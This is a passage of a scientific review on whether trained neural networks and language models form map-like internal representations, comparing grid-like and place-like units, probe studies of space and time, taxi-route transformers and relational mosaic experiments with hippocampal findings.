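In general, the matches lower in the table are less likely to arise by accident and give better evidence of how a system works. Two clocks can have identical dials although one runs on a pendulum and the other on a quartz crystal. Stopping the pendulum would reveal a difference that can't be seen by watching the hands.

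### The first lattices in trained networks

A recurrent network feeds its activity at each step into the next step, so it can keep a running total of movements. In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained networks of 100 recurrent units on path integration, which here meant computing a simulated animal's x and y coordinates from its speed and direction. Training also discouraged high activity and large input and output weights.

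Some units developed lattices, which were square or rectangular in square arenas and closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal arenas. Other units responded along a wall or in parallel bands, and most of the rest had stable but irregular patterns. Real grid cells usually form triangular lattices even in square boxes. Cueva and Wei suggested that this difference might arise because laboratory rats have also lived in spaces of other shapes, and that rats raised in a single square enclosure might develop square lattices.

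Units that responded to walls appeared first in the network's training, and grid-like units appeared later. The corresponding cells in young rats follow the same order, with border cells present about two weeks after birth and grid cells maturing at about four weeks. This early comparison of network training with rat development covered only two cell types, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

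In the same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues described a larger network trained to output the activity of simulated place cells with bell-shaped (Gaussian) fields. The grid-like units were in a layer between the recurrent units and the output. During training, the program randomly switched off half of that layer's units at a time, a technique called dropout.

*A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2019) tried to explain when such lattices appear. Their 2023 paper, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, develops the theory further and criticises both earlier models. Researchers usually measure lattices with a grid score, which is high when a firing map looks the same after a 60-degree rotation. Banino's units scored no higher than maps made by blurring random noise. When a wall was removed and the simulated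 animal walked past where it had been, the activity of Banino's network usually froze at the values it had reached at the edge.

Sorscher and colleagues used a simpler recurrent network. They gave each target place field a surround, a ring in which the output fell below its resting level, and prevented the recurrent units from having negative activity. Many units then developed regular triangular lattices. With a mild penalty on large weights, the network could also track position beyond the walls of its training arena.

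The resemblance went beyond single units. Sorscher and colleagues applied persistent homology, the method Gardner and colleagues used on recordings from rats, and found that the network's stable activity patterns also formed a torus. The torus was only approximate across all 4,096 units, because many had irregular firing patterns, but it was closer to perfect among units with high grid scores.

### How the target produces a lattice

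Sorscher and colleagues tried different targets in three types of network, and the shape of the lattice followed the same pattern in all three.

| Target place fields | Can activity or weights be negative? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Broad, without a surround | Yes | Square lattices |
| With a surround | Yes | Irregular patterns |
| With a surround | No | Triangular lattices |

One of the three networks did no path integration and only converted one code for position into another. The theory explains why it still developed lattices. All three networks had to build their target place fields by adding up the activity of their units. The most efficient units for this carry the patterns that contribute most to the target fields, and those patterns are approximately parallel stripes.

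The target determines which stripes contribute most. Suppose each target field is a narrow bell curve of width a minus a broad one of width b, with the same total volume. The contribution of stripes that are 2π/k apart is proportional to

[exp(−a²k²/2) − exp(−b²k²/2)]².

This is close to zero for very broad and very fine stripes, and largest when

k² = 4 ln(b/a) / (b² − a²).

If the widths a and b are 10 and 20 centimetres, the best stripes are about 65 centimetres apart. Three sets of these stripes form a triangular lattice, as in the formula for grid cells in the second section, and its peaks are about 75 centimetres apart. Doubling both widths doubles the spacing. A single bell curve has no preferred spacing in a large arena, because its largest component is a uniform level of activity.

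Requiring activity to be non-negative favours triangular grids. The sum of the three waves in the grid-cell formula ranges from −1.5 to 3, while the sum of two waves at right angles ranges from −2 to 2. The triangular pattern therefore falls less far below zero relative to its peaks and needs less adjustment to become non-negative.

### Eleven thousand networks

None of these formulas includes movement. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) argued that grid-like units had been attributed to path integration when they resulted from the choice of training target. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square, varying the type of network, the activation function, the training method and the target.

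Most of the networks that Schaeffer and colleagues trained learned to track position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed anything like a grid cell, even though a network needed only one unit with a grid score above 0.8 to qualify. They also concentrated on settings close to those that had produced lattices before, which should have increased the number of networks that qualified.

Networks trained to output coordinates or simple Gaussian fields did not develop lattices of any shape. (Cueva and Wei had obtained square lattices from coordinates, but with a different training method.) Even target fields with a surround usually did not produce them. The published papers described target fields made from two bell curves of equal height, but the code used curves of approximately equal volume. When Schaeffer and colleagues used equal heights, the lattices disappeared. The theory explains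 why. In the example above, a broad curve of equal height would have four times the volume of the narrow one, so a uniform level of activity would dominate.

The theory worked less well for other targets. Schaeffer and colleagues trained 1,086 networks with surrounds that the theory predicted would produce lattices. Only one did better than the networks trained on the original code's target, and two others with the same settings as that one but different random starting points did poorly.

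Almost all the networks that did form lattices had only one grid spacing, which depended on the width of the target fields, whereas animals have several modules with different spacings. When the targets were more like real place cells, with fields of different sizes and several fields per cell, the networks still tracked position well but had no grid cells.

In the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), Fiete says that relaxing any requirement on the output makes lattices much less likely. If nobody had known about grid cells, these models would probably not have predicted them.

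Schaeffer and colleagues point out that networks trained for different goals can develop similar units, so a unit that matches a brain cell doesn't establish the brain's goal. They also note that networks trained for the same goal can develop different units, so even the right goal may not produce the brain's solution.

### The reply and what remains in dispute

Sorscher and colleagues replied to the criticism in 2022. According to Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), who respond in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Sorscher's group treated it as a complaint about fine-tuning and argued that the existing theory already covered the negative results. They also argued that the lattices were robust to changes in the width of the target fields, and offered new code that produced lattices from Gaussian targets.

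Schaeffer and colleagues answer that the reply tested only widths from 11 to 13 centimetres. When they tested widths from 8 to 20 centimetres, the lattices were still sensitive to width, even in networks as large as the reply's. The new code produced square lattices and used a more complex network with a high dropout rate. Reducing the dropout, or changing the learning rate or training method, removed the lattices without harming path integration.

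The two sides agree on more than the exchange suggests. Both accept that the shape of the target fields is crucial, and the opening summary of Sorscher and colleagues' 2023 paper calls surrounds essential. They mainly disagree about whether it is fair to present the lattices as a result of learning path integration. The critics seem to be right about this, because most networks learn path integration without developing lattices, and one of Sorscher and colleagues' own networks developed them without path integration.

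*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews two decades of theories of grid cells. (Whittington also helped design the Tolman-Eichenbaum machine.) Dorrell and Whittington don't consider the need for fine-tuning a fatal problem, since the brain could use the right settings. They are more troubled by the surrounds given to the simulated place cells, because plain bell curves fit real place cells better.

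They also find that in models without path integration, the grid cells' lattices fall into two groups rotated by 30 degrees from each other. The lattices in a real module are aligned, and adding path integration to the models aligns theirs too. This makes sense because when the lattices are shifted copies of one another, the same rule for a step north works everywhere. But such a module is inefficient for only recording position, because if one cell can't distinguish two places, no other cell in the module can either.

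Dorrell and Whittington then compare which codes are best when there are few neurons for the number of places.

| How the model scores a code for position | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rewarding greater separation between places that are already easy to tell apart | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
| Rewards only the separation of places that are still hard to tell apart | Place cells with several scattered fields | Several modules of grid cells |

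With plenty of neurons, ordinary place cells are best in all four cases. So on this account, grid cells are a good way to both track movement and distinguish many places with limited resources. This is more specific than the original claim that grid cells follow from path integration, and it explains why so many networks could work without them.

Recent models fit this narrower view. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* describes a network that learned path integration and developed place-like units that remapped between environments, but no grid-like units. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) still cites it as established that networks trained on path integration develop grid-like patterns. But when it combines earlier models of place and grid cells in one network, that network produces irregular stripes and scattered fields rather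 than triangular lattices.

A separate dispute concerns whole populations of units. In 2021, Aran Nayebi and colleagues fitted weighted sums of networks' firing maps to maps recorded from the entorhinal cortex of mice. They reported that networks trained with surrounds could predict the recordings almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues found that networks whose activity varied in more independent ways scored higher, perhaps because the fitting procedure had more patterns to combine. They called their evidence preliminary, but other groups found the same relationship for vision in macaques and hearing in people. A high score may therefore partly reflect how varied a network's activity is, not how closely it resembles the brain's.

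### Place-like units in networks that recognise objects

Place-like units need even less specialised training than grid-like ones. Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott (2007), in *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells*, trained a model on what a simulated animal saw as it moved. The model learned features that changed slowly, then recoded them so that few units were active at once. The model's units came to resemble place cells, head-direction cells or cells that respond to the location in view, depending only on how the animal moved. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, reported grid-like units in networks trained on non-spatial tasks. They concluded that grid codes are useful to both brains and machines, but the result could also mean that the criteria for a grid-like unit are too easy to meet.

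In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love (2024) gave object-recognition networks images of a simulated room from different positions and directions. The networks contained many units that would be classified as place, border or head-direction cells. Untrained networks with random weights did too. When the researchers left out the units that looked most spatial, they could still estimate position from the others with little loss of accuracy.

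This probably happens because a small step changes the view only slightly, so a unit that responds to the image usually changes its activity gradually across the room. Some of the resulting maps will happen to have a single peak, and others will be highest along a wall, even if no part of the network keeps track of location.

This is strong evidence against treating a place-like unit as a sign of a cognitive map, but weaker evidence that place cells are superfluous in animals. Real place cells can keep firing in the dark, when a network that depends on images could not distinguish one place from another. The network also never uses its position for anything, so removing units shows only which units an experimenter needs to estimate position. In Robinson and colleagues' experiment on mice, by contrast, activating place cells affected behaviour in a way that activating other neurons did not.

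The labels can still be hard to apply. *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents* describes agents that learned to navigate by trial and error. About 23 per cent of their units responded to the same region, often near the edge, in different environments. These units could be compared either to boundary cells or to hippocampal neurons that don't remap. Most of the others, 66 per cent of the total, responded to a mixture of location and landmarks. Place-cell firing also depends on more than position. Bingman (2025), in *Emergence of orthogonal hippocampal representations during spatial learning*, notes that researchers spent more than 20 years trying to explain almost all variation in it by position, although O'Keefe and Dostrovsky had reported other influences from the start.

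### Comparing how mice and models learn

In *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025) followed whole populations of neurons throughout learning rather than relying on cell types. Eleven mice with their heads held still ran along two virtual tracks. Both tracks had a near and a far reward zone, but one gave water at the near zone and the other at the far zone. A pattern on the walls early in each track showed which track it was. The rest, including the grey stretches and both reward zones, looked the same on both tracks, so the mouse had to remember the pattern.

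The experimenters imaged about 4,700 hippocampal cells per mouse in each session and tracked most of them over several weeks. At first, the mice licked everywhere. They then licked at both reward zones, learned to stop after getting the water, and finally licked only at the correct zone.

The activity of their cells also changed in stages. Different grey stretches produced similar patterns at first, and these were the first patterns to become distinct. Next, activity just before the far reward zone began to differ between the two tracks, and then activity just before the near zone did the same. By the end, the patterns for most matching places on the two tracks were nearly *orthogonal*, meaning they had almost no overlap. The exceptions were the beginning and end of the tracks, which makes sense because a mouse that has finished one trial doesn't yet know which track comes next.

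A network can predict what comes next without separating its patterns so completely. Suppose three units have activity (10, 1, 0) before the near zone on one track and (10, 0, 1) at the same place on the other. The cosine between these patterns is 0.99, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are orthogonal. But subtracting the third unit's activity from the second's gives 1 on one track and −1 on the other, which is enough to tell the tracks apart. The same subtraction gives the same results for the patterns (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are orthogonal.

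Sun and colleagues trained several models to predict the sequence of sights on the tracks.

| Model | Orthogonal patterns at the end? | Same order of learning as the mice? |
|---|---|---|
| Clone-structured graph | Yes | Yes |
| Recurrent network with softmax activation | Yes | No |
| Recurrent network of spiking units with a local learning rule | Yes | No |
| Recurrent network with rectified linear activation | No | Not applicable |
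| LSTM, a recurrent network with a more elaborate memory | No | Not applicable |
| Transformer | No | Not applicable |

The transformers and LSTMs predicted accurately but produced orthogonal patterns only when training explicitly rewarded orthogonality. Two kinds of recurrent network ended up with patterns like those of the mice, but often separated the places before the near zone too early. Only the clone-structured graph, which gives identical sights different hidden states depending on their context, also consistently matched the order in which the patterns separated in the mice.

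This comparison rules out models that a comparison of the finished maps would not have. It doesn't show that the hippocampus uses the same learning procedure as the graph, which repeatedly re-estimates the probabilities of moving between its hidden states. Sun and colleagues leave open how neurons could produce the same result. The order is also an average, and individual mice varied considerably. For transformers, the result applies to networks trained on this task in the usual way. The navigation experiments in the previous section showed that transformers of the same design can form quite different internal maps when trained differently.

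### Removing the grid-like units

Grid cells are thought to support path integration in the brain. If grid-like units do the same in a network, removing them should impair its path integration. Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, tested this by removing units from a trained recurrent network. Path integration depended on units that fired in bands, and the grid-like units were not crucial.

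The band-like units were also the ones whose activity kept the form of a torus across environments. A set of band cells goes through a repeating cycle as the animal moves in one direction, and two such cycles in different directions together make a torus. Finding a torus is therefore not enough to show that a network tracks position with grid cells.

Dorrell and Whittington describe a later analysis by Tianhao Chu and colleagues, which found that the network splits movement across a floor into two one-dimensional problems, with a group of band-like units keeping track of each. The network then combines the bands into lattices because its target rewards lattices.

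The brain seems to work differently. In the leading theory, each grid cell excites cells that have the same lattice but respond mainly when the animal moves in a certain direction. These cells then excite grid cells whose lattices are shifted in that direction, which moves the activity along. Experimenters have found such cells in the entorhinal cortex, and the connections they infer from the timing of spikes fit the theory. Dorrell and Whittington know of no network trained on path integration that has developed this mechanism. Damage also has different effects. Mice became worse at path integration when Gil and colleagues disrupted their grid cells, but Schøyen and colleagues' network could still path-integrate without its grid-like units.

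## Do language models build maps of relations?

Language models form internal structures that match relations in the world or in a text, but these structures vary in kind. Models learn from text where cities are and when people lived, and a linear probe can read this information from their activations. A model can also form new structures while it reads a prompt, such as a description of an unfamiliar family. Experiments on 11 models in 2026 suggest that models mostly store such a family as separate links between pairs of people, and combine the links when a question requires it. This is more like a graph than the grid code, which gives every place a position in one system of coordinates. A model may form an accurate structure and still be unable to use it.

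### Places and dates learned in training

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from language models. They fed the names of almost 40,000 cities, lakes, buildings and other places into Llama 2 models and recorded the activation vector at the end of each name. They then trained linear probes to estimate latitude and longitude from these vectors. Other probes estimated dates. The table shows how well the probes did on names they weren't trained on in the largest model (70 billion parameters).

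| What the probe estimated | Variation explained (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 91 |
| Location of places in the United States | 86 |
| Location of places in New York City | 36 |
| When historical figures died | 84 |
| When songs, films and books came out | 89 |
| When news headlines appeared | 75 |

Larger models generally gave better results. More complex probes did little better than linear ones, so the information was already in a simple form.

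However, a probe can make a model's map look better than it is. Suppose a model records only which country each place is in. A probe trained on the places' true coordinates could learn to put every city at the center of its country. Its estimates would look fairly accurate, but the geometry would come from the probe, not the model.

To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. They measured error as the share of places that the probe put closer to a target's true location than it put the target itself. Random guessing would give 50 per cent. In the largest model, the average error was 7 per cent when the country was in the training data and 16 per cent when it was not. The probe tended to put the missing country in roughly the right position relative to others, but at the wrong coordinates. This is evidence that the model stores more than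 a list of countries, although it might store a hierarchy of regions that cross national borders.

Gurnee and Tegmark also found a single neuron in a smaller Llama 2 model whose activity tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed its activity at different values while the model completed a sentence about when a famous work appeared, the predicted decade changed. This suggests that the model uses this date information, but the published test covered one neuron and three works.

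*More than Correlation* (2023) also used linear probes to recover the coordinates of cities from two other language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, and presents this as evidence that the models learn the geometry of the world. As the example of the countries shows, accurate probes alone can't establish this.

### A street map learned from taxi routes

A model's map is easier to judge when researchers know exactly what the model should have learned. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, which they treated as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each route listed a start, a destination, and then moves such as "north" or "south-west". One model learned from shortest paths, another from shortest paths with some variation to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks.

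The models did well on two common tests. Nearly all the turns they predicted were legal, and a linear probe identified the current intersection in over 90 per cent of cases. The model trained on shortest paths also found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of places.

Predicting legal moves can be very weak evidence of a map. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that chose columns at random, without tracking the board, would choose a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, because columns rarely fill up until near the end.

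Vafa and colleagues therefore devised a stricter test. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the driver has the same options after both, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations. In another test, they forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen move with the legal move to which the model gave the lowest probability.

| Training routes | Score for accepting the same continuations (1 is perfect) | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each move | Valid routes with a 75 per cent chance |
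|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 99% | 66% | 0% |
| Varied shortest paths | 0.05 | 96% | 64% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 51% |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that each model's routes implied. Even the random-walk model's map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. For comparison, they drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate as the model's. This map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not simply random. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were far from recovering the street map.

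### An accurate map and a mistaken position

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk model and found that its impossible directions came mainly from errors in its representation of its position, rather than in its map. A driver with a perfect street plan will also give impossible directions if she is a few blocks from where she thinks she is.

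The researchers averaged the model's activations over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave each intersection its own vector. They then compared new activations with the averages to tell where the taxi was, and were right at least nine times out of ten for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

They then tested whether the model used these vectors. They chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the destination but required different moves. When the taxi was at one intersection, they subtracted its vector from the model's activations and added the vector for the other. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the model then chose the move that would have been right from the other intersection. It did so in 8 per cent of cases when they used vectors for random intersections, and never without the edit.

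The model had also learned how streets connect the intersections. Beckmann and colleagues inserted the vector for an intersection, gave the model a move and checked which intersection's vector grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 77 per cent of streets and in the top five for 93 per cent. Another part of the model's activity encoded the direction of the destination. Removing this "compass" left the model's moves legal but made it much worse at reaching distant destinations.

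The model tends to lose track of its position because the vectors for different intersections overlap. About 4,500 vectors are mostly confined to 244 dimensions, and the average angle between a vector and its nearest neighbour is 48 degrees. At that angle, a signal of strength 1 for one intersection also counts as a signal of about 0.67 for the other. This does little harm while the signal for the true position is strong. But the tests by Vafa and colleagues used journeys much longer than most of those in training. Late in a long journey, with the destination still far away, the signal for the true position weakened, and the signal for a wrong intersection could exceed it.

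Strengthening the correct signal after each move raised the share of journeys without an illegal move from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and success with detours from 63 to 72 per cent. The score for accepting the same continuations rose from 0.52 to 0.69, still well short of perfect. In the pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues inspected for this last test, the model's activations always indicated the correct shared intersection, even when the model failed the test. The test therefore detected a real weakness, but that weakness was not the incoherent map that Vafa and colleagues inferred.

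The original verdict is better supported for the models trained on shortest paths. By the same measure, only 13 per cent of intersections were reliably identifiable in one of them and 17 per cent in the other. Training only on efficient routes gives a model little practice with the rest of the city. The result agrees with Baumgartner and colleagues' earlier finding that random walks give a transformer a cleaner map than shortest paths do.

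The random-walk model's map depends less on distance than the place-cell map does. Place cells with nearby fields fire together, and locking a door between two boxes hardly changed them. In the random-walk model, the intersections with the most similar vectors are usually those that allow the same moves, wherever they are in the city. This limits the damage when the model confuses two intersections, because a move that is legal at one is often legal at the other.

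Beckmann and colleagues argue that the model meets the philosophers' condition of exploiting a structural correspondence. The edits show that its position code guides its moves, but they changed only the taxi's represented position and left the connections between intersections intact. Similarly, Robinson and colleagues activated place cells in mice without altering the links between them. Testing whether the model uses the connections between intersections would require adding a false street and checking whether the model's moves follow it.

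### Words that rearrange into a grid

The taxi models were trained on millions of routes through a single city, but a language model often has to work out a new structure from one prompt. Vafa and colleagues gave eight language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues settled who sat where. But when two different sets of clues left the same possibilities open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and scored only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency.

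Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, looked for such structures in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then generated a long list of words by a random walk, so each word was next to the previous one on the grid. The prompt contained only this list, with no description of the grid, and the model had to predict the next word.

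As the list grew, the average activation vectors for the words rearranged. When Park and colleagues plotted the two directions in which the vectors varied most, the words formed a rough copy of the grid. The same thing happened with words arranged in a ring.

To measure the match, they calculated

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where the sum runs over pairs of neighbouring words and hᵢ is the average vector for word i. This quantity, called the Dirichlet energy, is low when neighbours have similar vectors. For example, suppose three words lie in a row and each vector is a single number. The values 0, 1 and 2 give an energy of 1 + 1 = 2, while 0, 2 and 1 give 4 + 1 = 5. In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the predictions began to improve rapidly.

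Words' existing meanings could interfere with how the model represented new relations between them. The model's activations for the days of the week already form a ring in the usual order. When a prompt linked the days in a different order, that ring remained in the two directions of greatest variation, and a ring in the new order appeared in the next two. The model still predicted the new order well when the prompt was long enough.

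This kind of rearrangement could simply result from self-attention, which adds information from earlier words to each word's vector. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour on the grid. If each word's vector absorbs a little from its neighbours, neighbouring words will end up with similar vectors, whether or not the model uses the resulting pattern. Park and colleagues found some evidence that the model does use it. In a preliminary test, changing the vectors along the main directions affected how well the model predicted valid next words.

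### Can a model use the new arrangement?

A useful map should help with more than the task that produced it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four open-weight models. In one condition, the model continued the list of words. In another, the list was in a user's message, and the model had to give the next word in its reply. The models reliably chose a valid word when they continued the list but struggled when they had to reply, even though the grid pattern was about equally clear in both conditions.

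In a harder task, the prompt gave the random walk and then examples of a rule, such as matching each word with the one two squares below it. Each model then had to apply the rule to a new word. On the four-by-four grid, the models were right about 40 per cent of the time. For rules that moved only one square, guessing among the word's known neighbours would have been right 33 per cent of the time.

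Some models were right more than 75 per cent of the time when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty. Lepori and colleagues also found that the grid pattern was weaker in the activations for the example words than in those for the walk. They call the patterns largely "inert", meaning that the models hold the information but can't apply it to a new task.

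Models that write out their reasoning before answering did somewhat better. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, both from 2025, could often apply the rules when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both versions of Gemini that Lepori and colleagues tested were almost perfect when the prompt gave the coordinates. The activations of these models are not public, so researchers cannot tell whether the models that failed formed no grid pattern or formed one they could not use.

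These results illustrate why philosophers require exploitation as well as correspondence. The words' vectors matched the grid closely enough that it was visible in a plot, but the match explained little of what the models did on the new tasks.

### Alice, Beth and Carol

Models do much better when a prompt states the relations in words. Albert Qin, Jonathan Cohen and Gautam Reddy tested this in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, using 11 models with public weights from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families. The smallest had about 600 million parameters and the largest about 70 billion. Each prompt stated two relationships among three people or things and then asked a question. For example:

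Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol. Is Carol's grandmother Alice?

Besides family trees, the 14 settings included comparisons of age and height, positions from east to west, interactions between genes, and equality between variables. The models had no special training for these tasks and saw no worked examples. Models with more than about ten billion parameters usually answered correctly, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

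Qin and colleagues used what they call mosaic experiments to find out how the models stored the relationships. The statements in a prompt can affect a transformer's later answer only through the activation vectors at their words. The researchers recorded these vectors at every layer for different prompts, combined vectors from different prompts into a mosaic, and then had the model answer a question from it.

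In the first experiment, the main prompt was about Alice, Beth and Carol. Another prompt said that Daisy has daughter Eve and Eve has daughter Fiona. Qin and colleagues replaced the vectors at the first mention of Beth with those at the first mention of Eve. If a model stores a relationship by attaching a fact to a name, Eve's vectors should encode that her mother is Daisy. If it stores the structure of the family separately, Eve's vectors should encode only that she fills the middle role, and she should take Beth's place in the main prompt's family.

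The models answered that Eve's mother was Alice, not Daisy. They also treated Carol as Eve's daughter and Alice's granddaughter. When Qin and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B to name Alice's daughter, it divided its probability between Beth and Eve, as expected if both names now filled the same role. Swapping the position signals for Alice and Beth changed the answers little, so the role was not just a word's position in the text.

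### How names and roles combine

Qin and colleagues next tested whether a model combines a name and a role by adding one vector to the other. If so, the vector a for name n in role s is approximately

a(n, s) ≈ name(n) + role(s).

The difference between two roles should then be the same whoever fills them. Qin and colleagues put Daisy first in one prompt and last in another, and subtracted her vectors in the first role from her vectors in the last. If the formula is right, her name cancels out and leaves only the change of role:

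a(Daisy, last) − a(Daisy, first) ≈ role(last) − role(first).

They added this difference to Alice's vectors and subtracted it from Carol's. The models then answered as if Alice and Carol had swapped places in the family. This held in most of the settings and models.

The Tolman-Eichenbaum machine (TEM) also separates what an item is from where it belongs, but it combines the two by multiplication. Addition would make it unclear who has which role if a model put the whole family into a single vector, because Alice in the first role plus Carol in the last gives the same total as Carol in the first plus Alice in the last. Language models avoid this problem because each name has its own vectors at its own position in the text.

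### Links or coordinates

A model could store the structure of the family in two ways. It could keep each stated relationship as a link and combine the links when needed to answer a question. Or it could give each person a position as it reads and update that position with every relationship, as path integration does with every step.

Generations make a simple coordinate system. If Alice is at 0 and each step from mother to daughter adds 1, the main prompt puts Beth at 1 and Carol at 2. The prompt "Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." instead puts Beth at −1 and Carol back at 0, which makes Carol Alice's sister.

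Qin and colleagues kept the main prompt's vectors for the first sentence and the second mention of Beth, but took the vectors for "has daughter Carol" from the other prompt. Those words are identical in the two prompts, so only what came before them could make their vectors differ.

| Source of the vectors | Alice | Beth | Carol | Carol's relation to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main prompt | 0 | 1 | 2 | Granddaughter |
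| Other prompt | 0 | −1 | 0 | Sister |
| Mosaic, if the model stores positions | 0 | 1 | 0 | Sister |

If the model stores links instead, Carol's vectors should encode only that she is Beth's daughter, which is true in both prompts. The model would combine this with the link from Alice to Beth in the main prompt and answer that Carol is Alice's granddaughter. The models usually gave this answer.

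This is evidence against a grid-like map. In a grid code, Carol's position would already reflect every step from Alice, so the model could find their relationship by comparing two positions. Carol's vectors seem to contain mainly the last step, so the model has to find the other link and join the two. This is closer to the first of Camp's imagined navigation systems, which stores pairs of places and chains them together when computing a route.

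A code that adds up steps does not suit family trees well, because the order of the relationships can matter. But the models also stored links in tasks about height and about east and west, where adding steps would work well. Their similarity to TEM is therefore only partial, since TEM computes positions as it goes.

However, the prompts contained only two links, which are easy to join. It is less clear what a model would do with a chain of 20, where positions would save far more work. Qin and colleagues also had the models answer without writing out their reasoning, and they suggest that a model that does write it out might revise its map along the way.

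### Exceptions in the family trees

The models sometimes seemed to use positions, most clearly with family trees when Qin and colleagues exchanged the two prompts. The mosaic now began with "Alice has mother Beth", and Carol's vectors came from the prompt in which she was Alice's granddaughter. In the generation system, Alice is at 0, Beth is at −1 and Carol is at 2.

For two of the questions about Alice and Carol, Gemma 3 27B answered as if Carol were Alice's granddaughter, which fits their positions. It also became less reliable about whether Beth was Carol's mother, even though both prompts had said so. Positions explain this too, since Beth and Carol are now three generations apart, whereas copying an extra link would not easily explain it. But with the same mosaic, the model answered another question as if Carol were Alice's sister, as the links imply.

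A model may therefore have information about both positions and links. In Llama 3.1 70B, the vectors at the second "daughter" depended on both relationships in the prompt, while those at "Carol" seemed to depend mostly on the latest one. Qin and colleagues do not know why a model uses positions for some questions and links for others. Given the exceptions, it is too strong to say that language models never build coordinate systems for relations.

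### Planting a false memory

To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", a model has to find Beth's role from her name, follow the link to the mother's role and find the name for that role. Qin and colleagues looked for the parts of self-attention that do this. Since a model searches by key and retrieves values, the name should need to be in a key when the model looks up a role from a name, and in a value when it looks up a name from a role.

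Qin and colleagues tested this by replacing selected keys and values with their averages over prompts with different names, which removed the information about names. The models could still answer if that information remained in the keys of the earlier layers and the values of the later ones, but not if it remained in the earlier values and later keys instead. In Gemma 3 27B, they could remove names from about 99 per cent of the keys and values before performance fell much. The roughly 200 left unchanged were enough for the model to answer the questions, though it did not necessarily depend on those particular ones.

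They then edited some of these values, replacing Alice's name with Daisy's. When asked, the model now named Daisy as Beth's mother but still named Beth as Alice's daughter. The edit had changed the relation in only one direction, and no consistent family tree could contain both answers.

Nobody has yet made such a specific change in a rat's hippocampus. The language model stores the two directions of a relation separately, so one can be wrong while the other is right. By contrast, moving a city on a paper map changes the distances to and from every other city together.

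### Counting characters along a line

Language models can represent a steadily changing quantity with something more like a coordinate. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, examines how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to infer the width from earlier lines, track how many characters the current line contains and judge whether the next word will fit. It receives the text as tokens of varying length, so it cannot find the number of characters by counting tokens.

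The researchers found that the model's activation for the character count moves along a curve as the line gets longer. Nearby counts have similar activations. A small set of features (patterns in the activations) can also describe the curve. Each feature is active over a limited range of counts, and neighbouring ranges overlap. The researchers compared these features with place cells, whose fields cover a track in much the same way.

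Some of the model's attention heads, the separate units that carry out self-attention, compare this count with the width of the line. They transform one curve so that it lines up with the other when the end of the line is near. Other features become active close to the limit, and the researchers compare these with cells that fire near the walls of an enclosure. The model then combines the space left with the length of the next word to determine whether to start a new line.

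When the researchers changed the count inside the model, its predictions of line breaks changed too. They also found sequences of characters, which they liken to visual illusions, that disrupted the count and led the model to misjudge the line. Unlike the order of a thermostat's states, the order of the activations matters here, because the model has to compare one length with another. But a line has only one dimension, and the comparison with place cells rests on the shape of the code and does not suggest that the model and the hippocampus produce it by the same mechanism.

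## When would a map inside an artificial model be about the world?

On the structural account, a map inside an artificial model is about the world if the model uses relations within the map and succeeds at its task because those relations match the world. This is hard to show for language models, because the structure of text partly mirrors the world's, and a model's map might help only because it matches the text. Williams argues that language models could still represent real places and people, and that rewarding true answers in training makes this more likely. Experiments have not settled the question, because none seems to have compared the map's match with the world against its match with the text.

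### An octopus on the telegraph line

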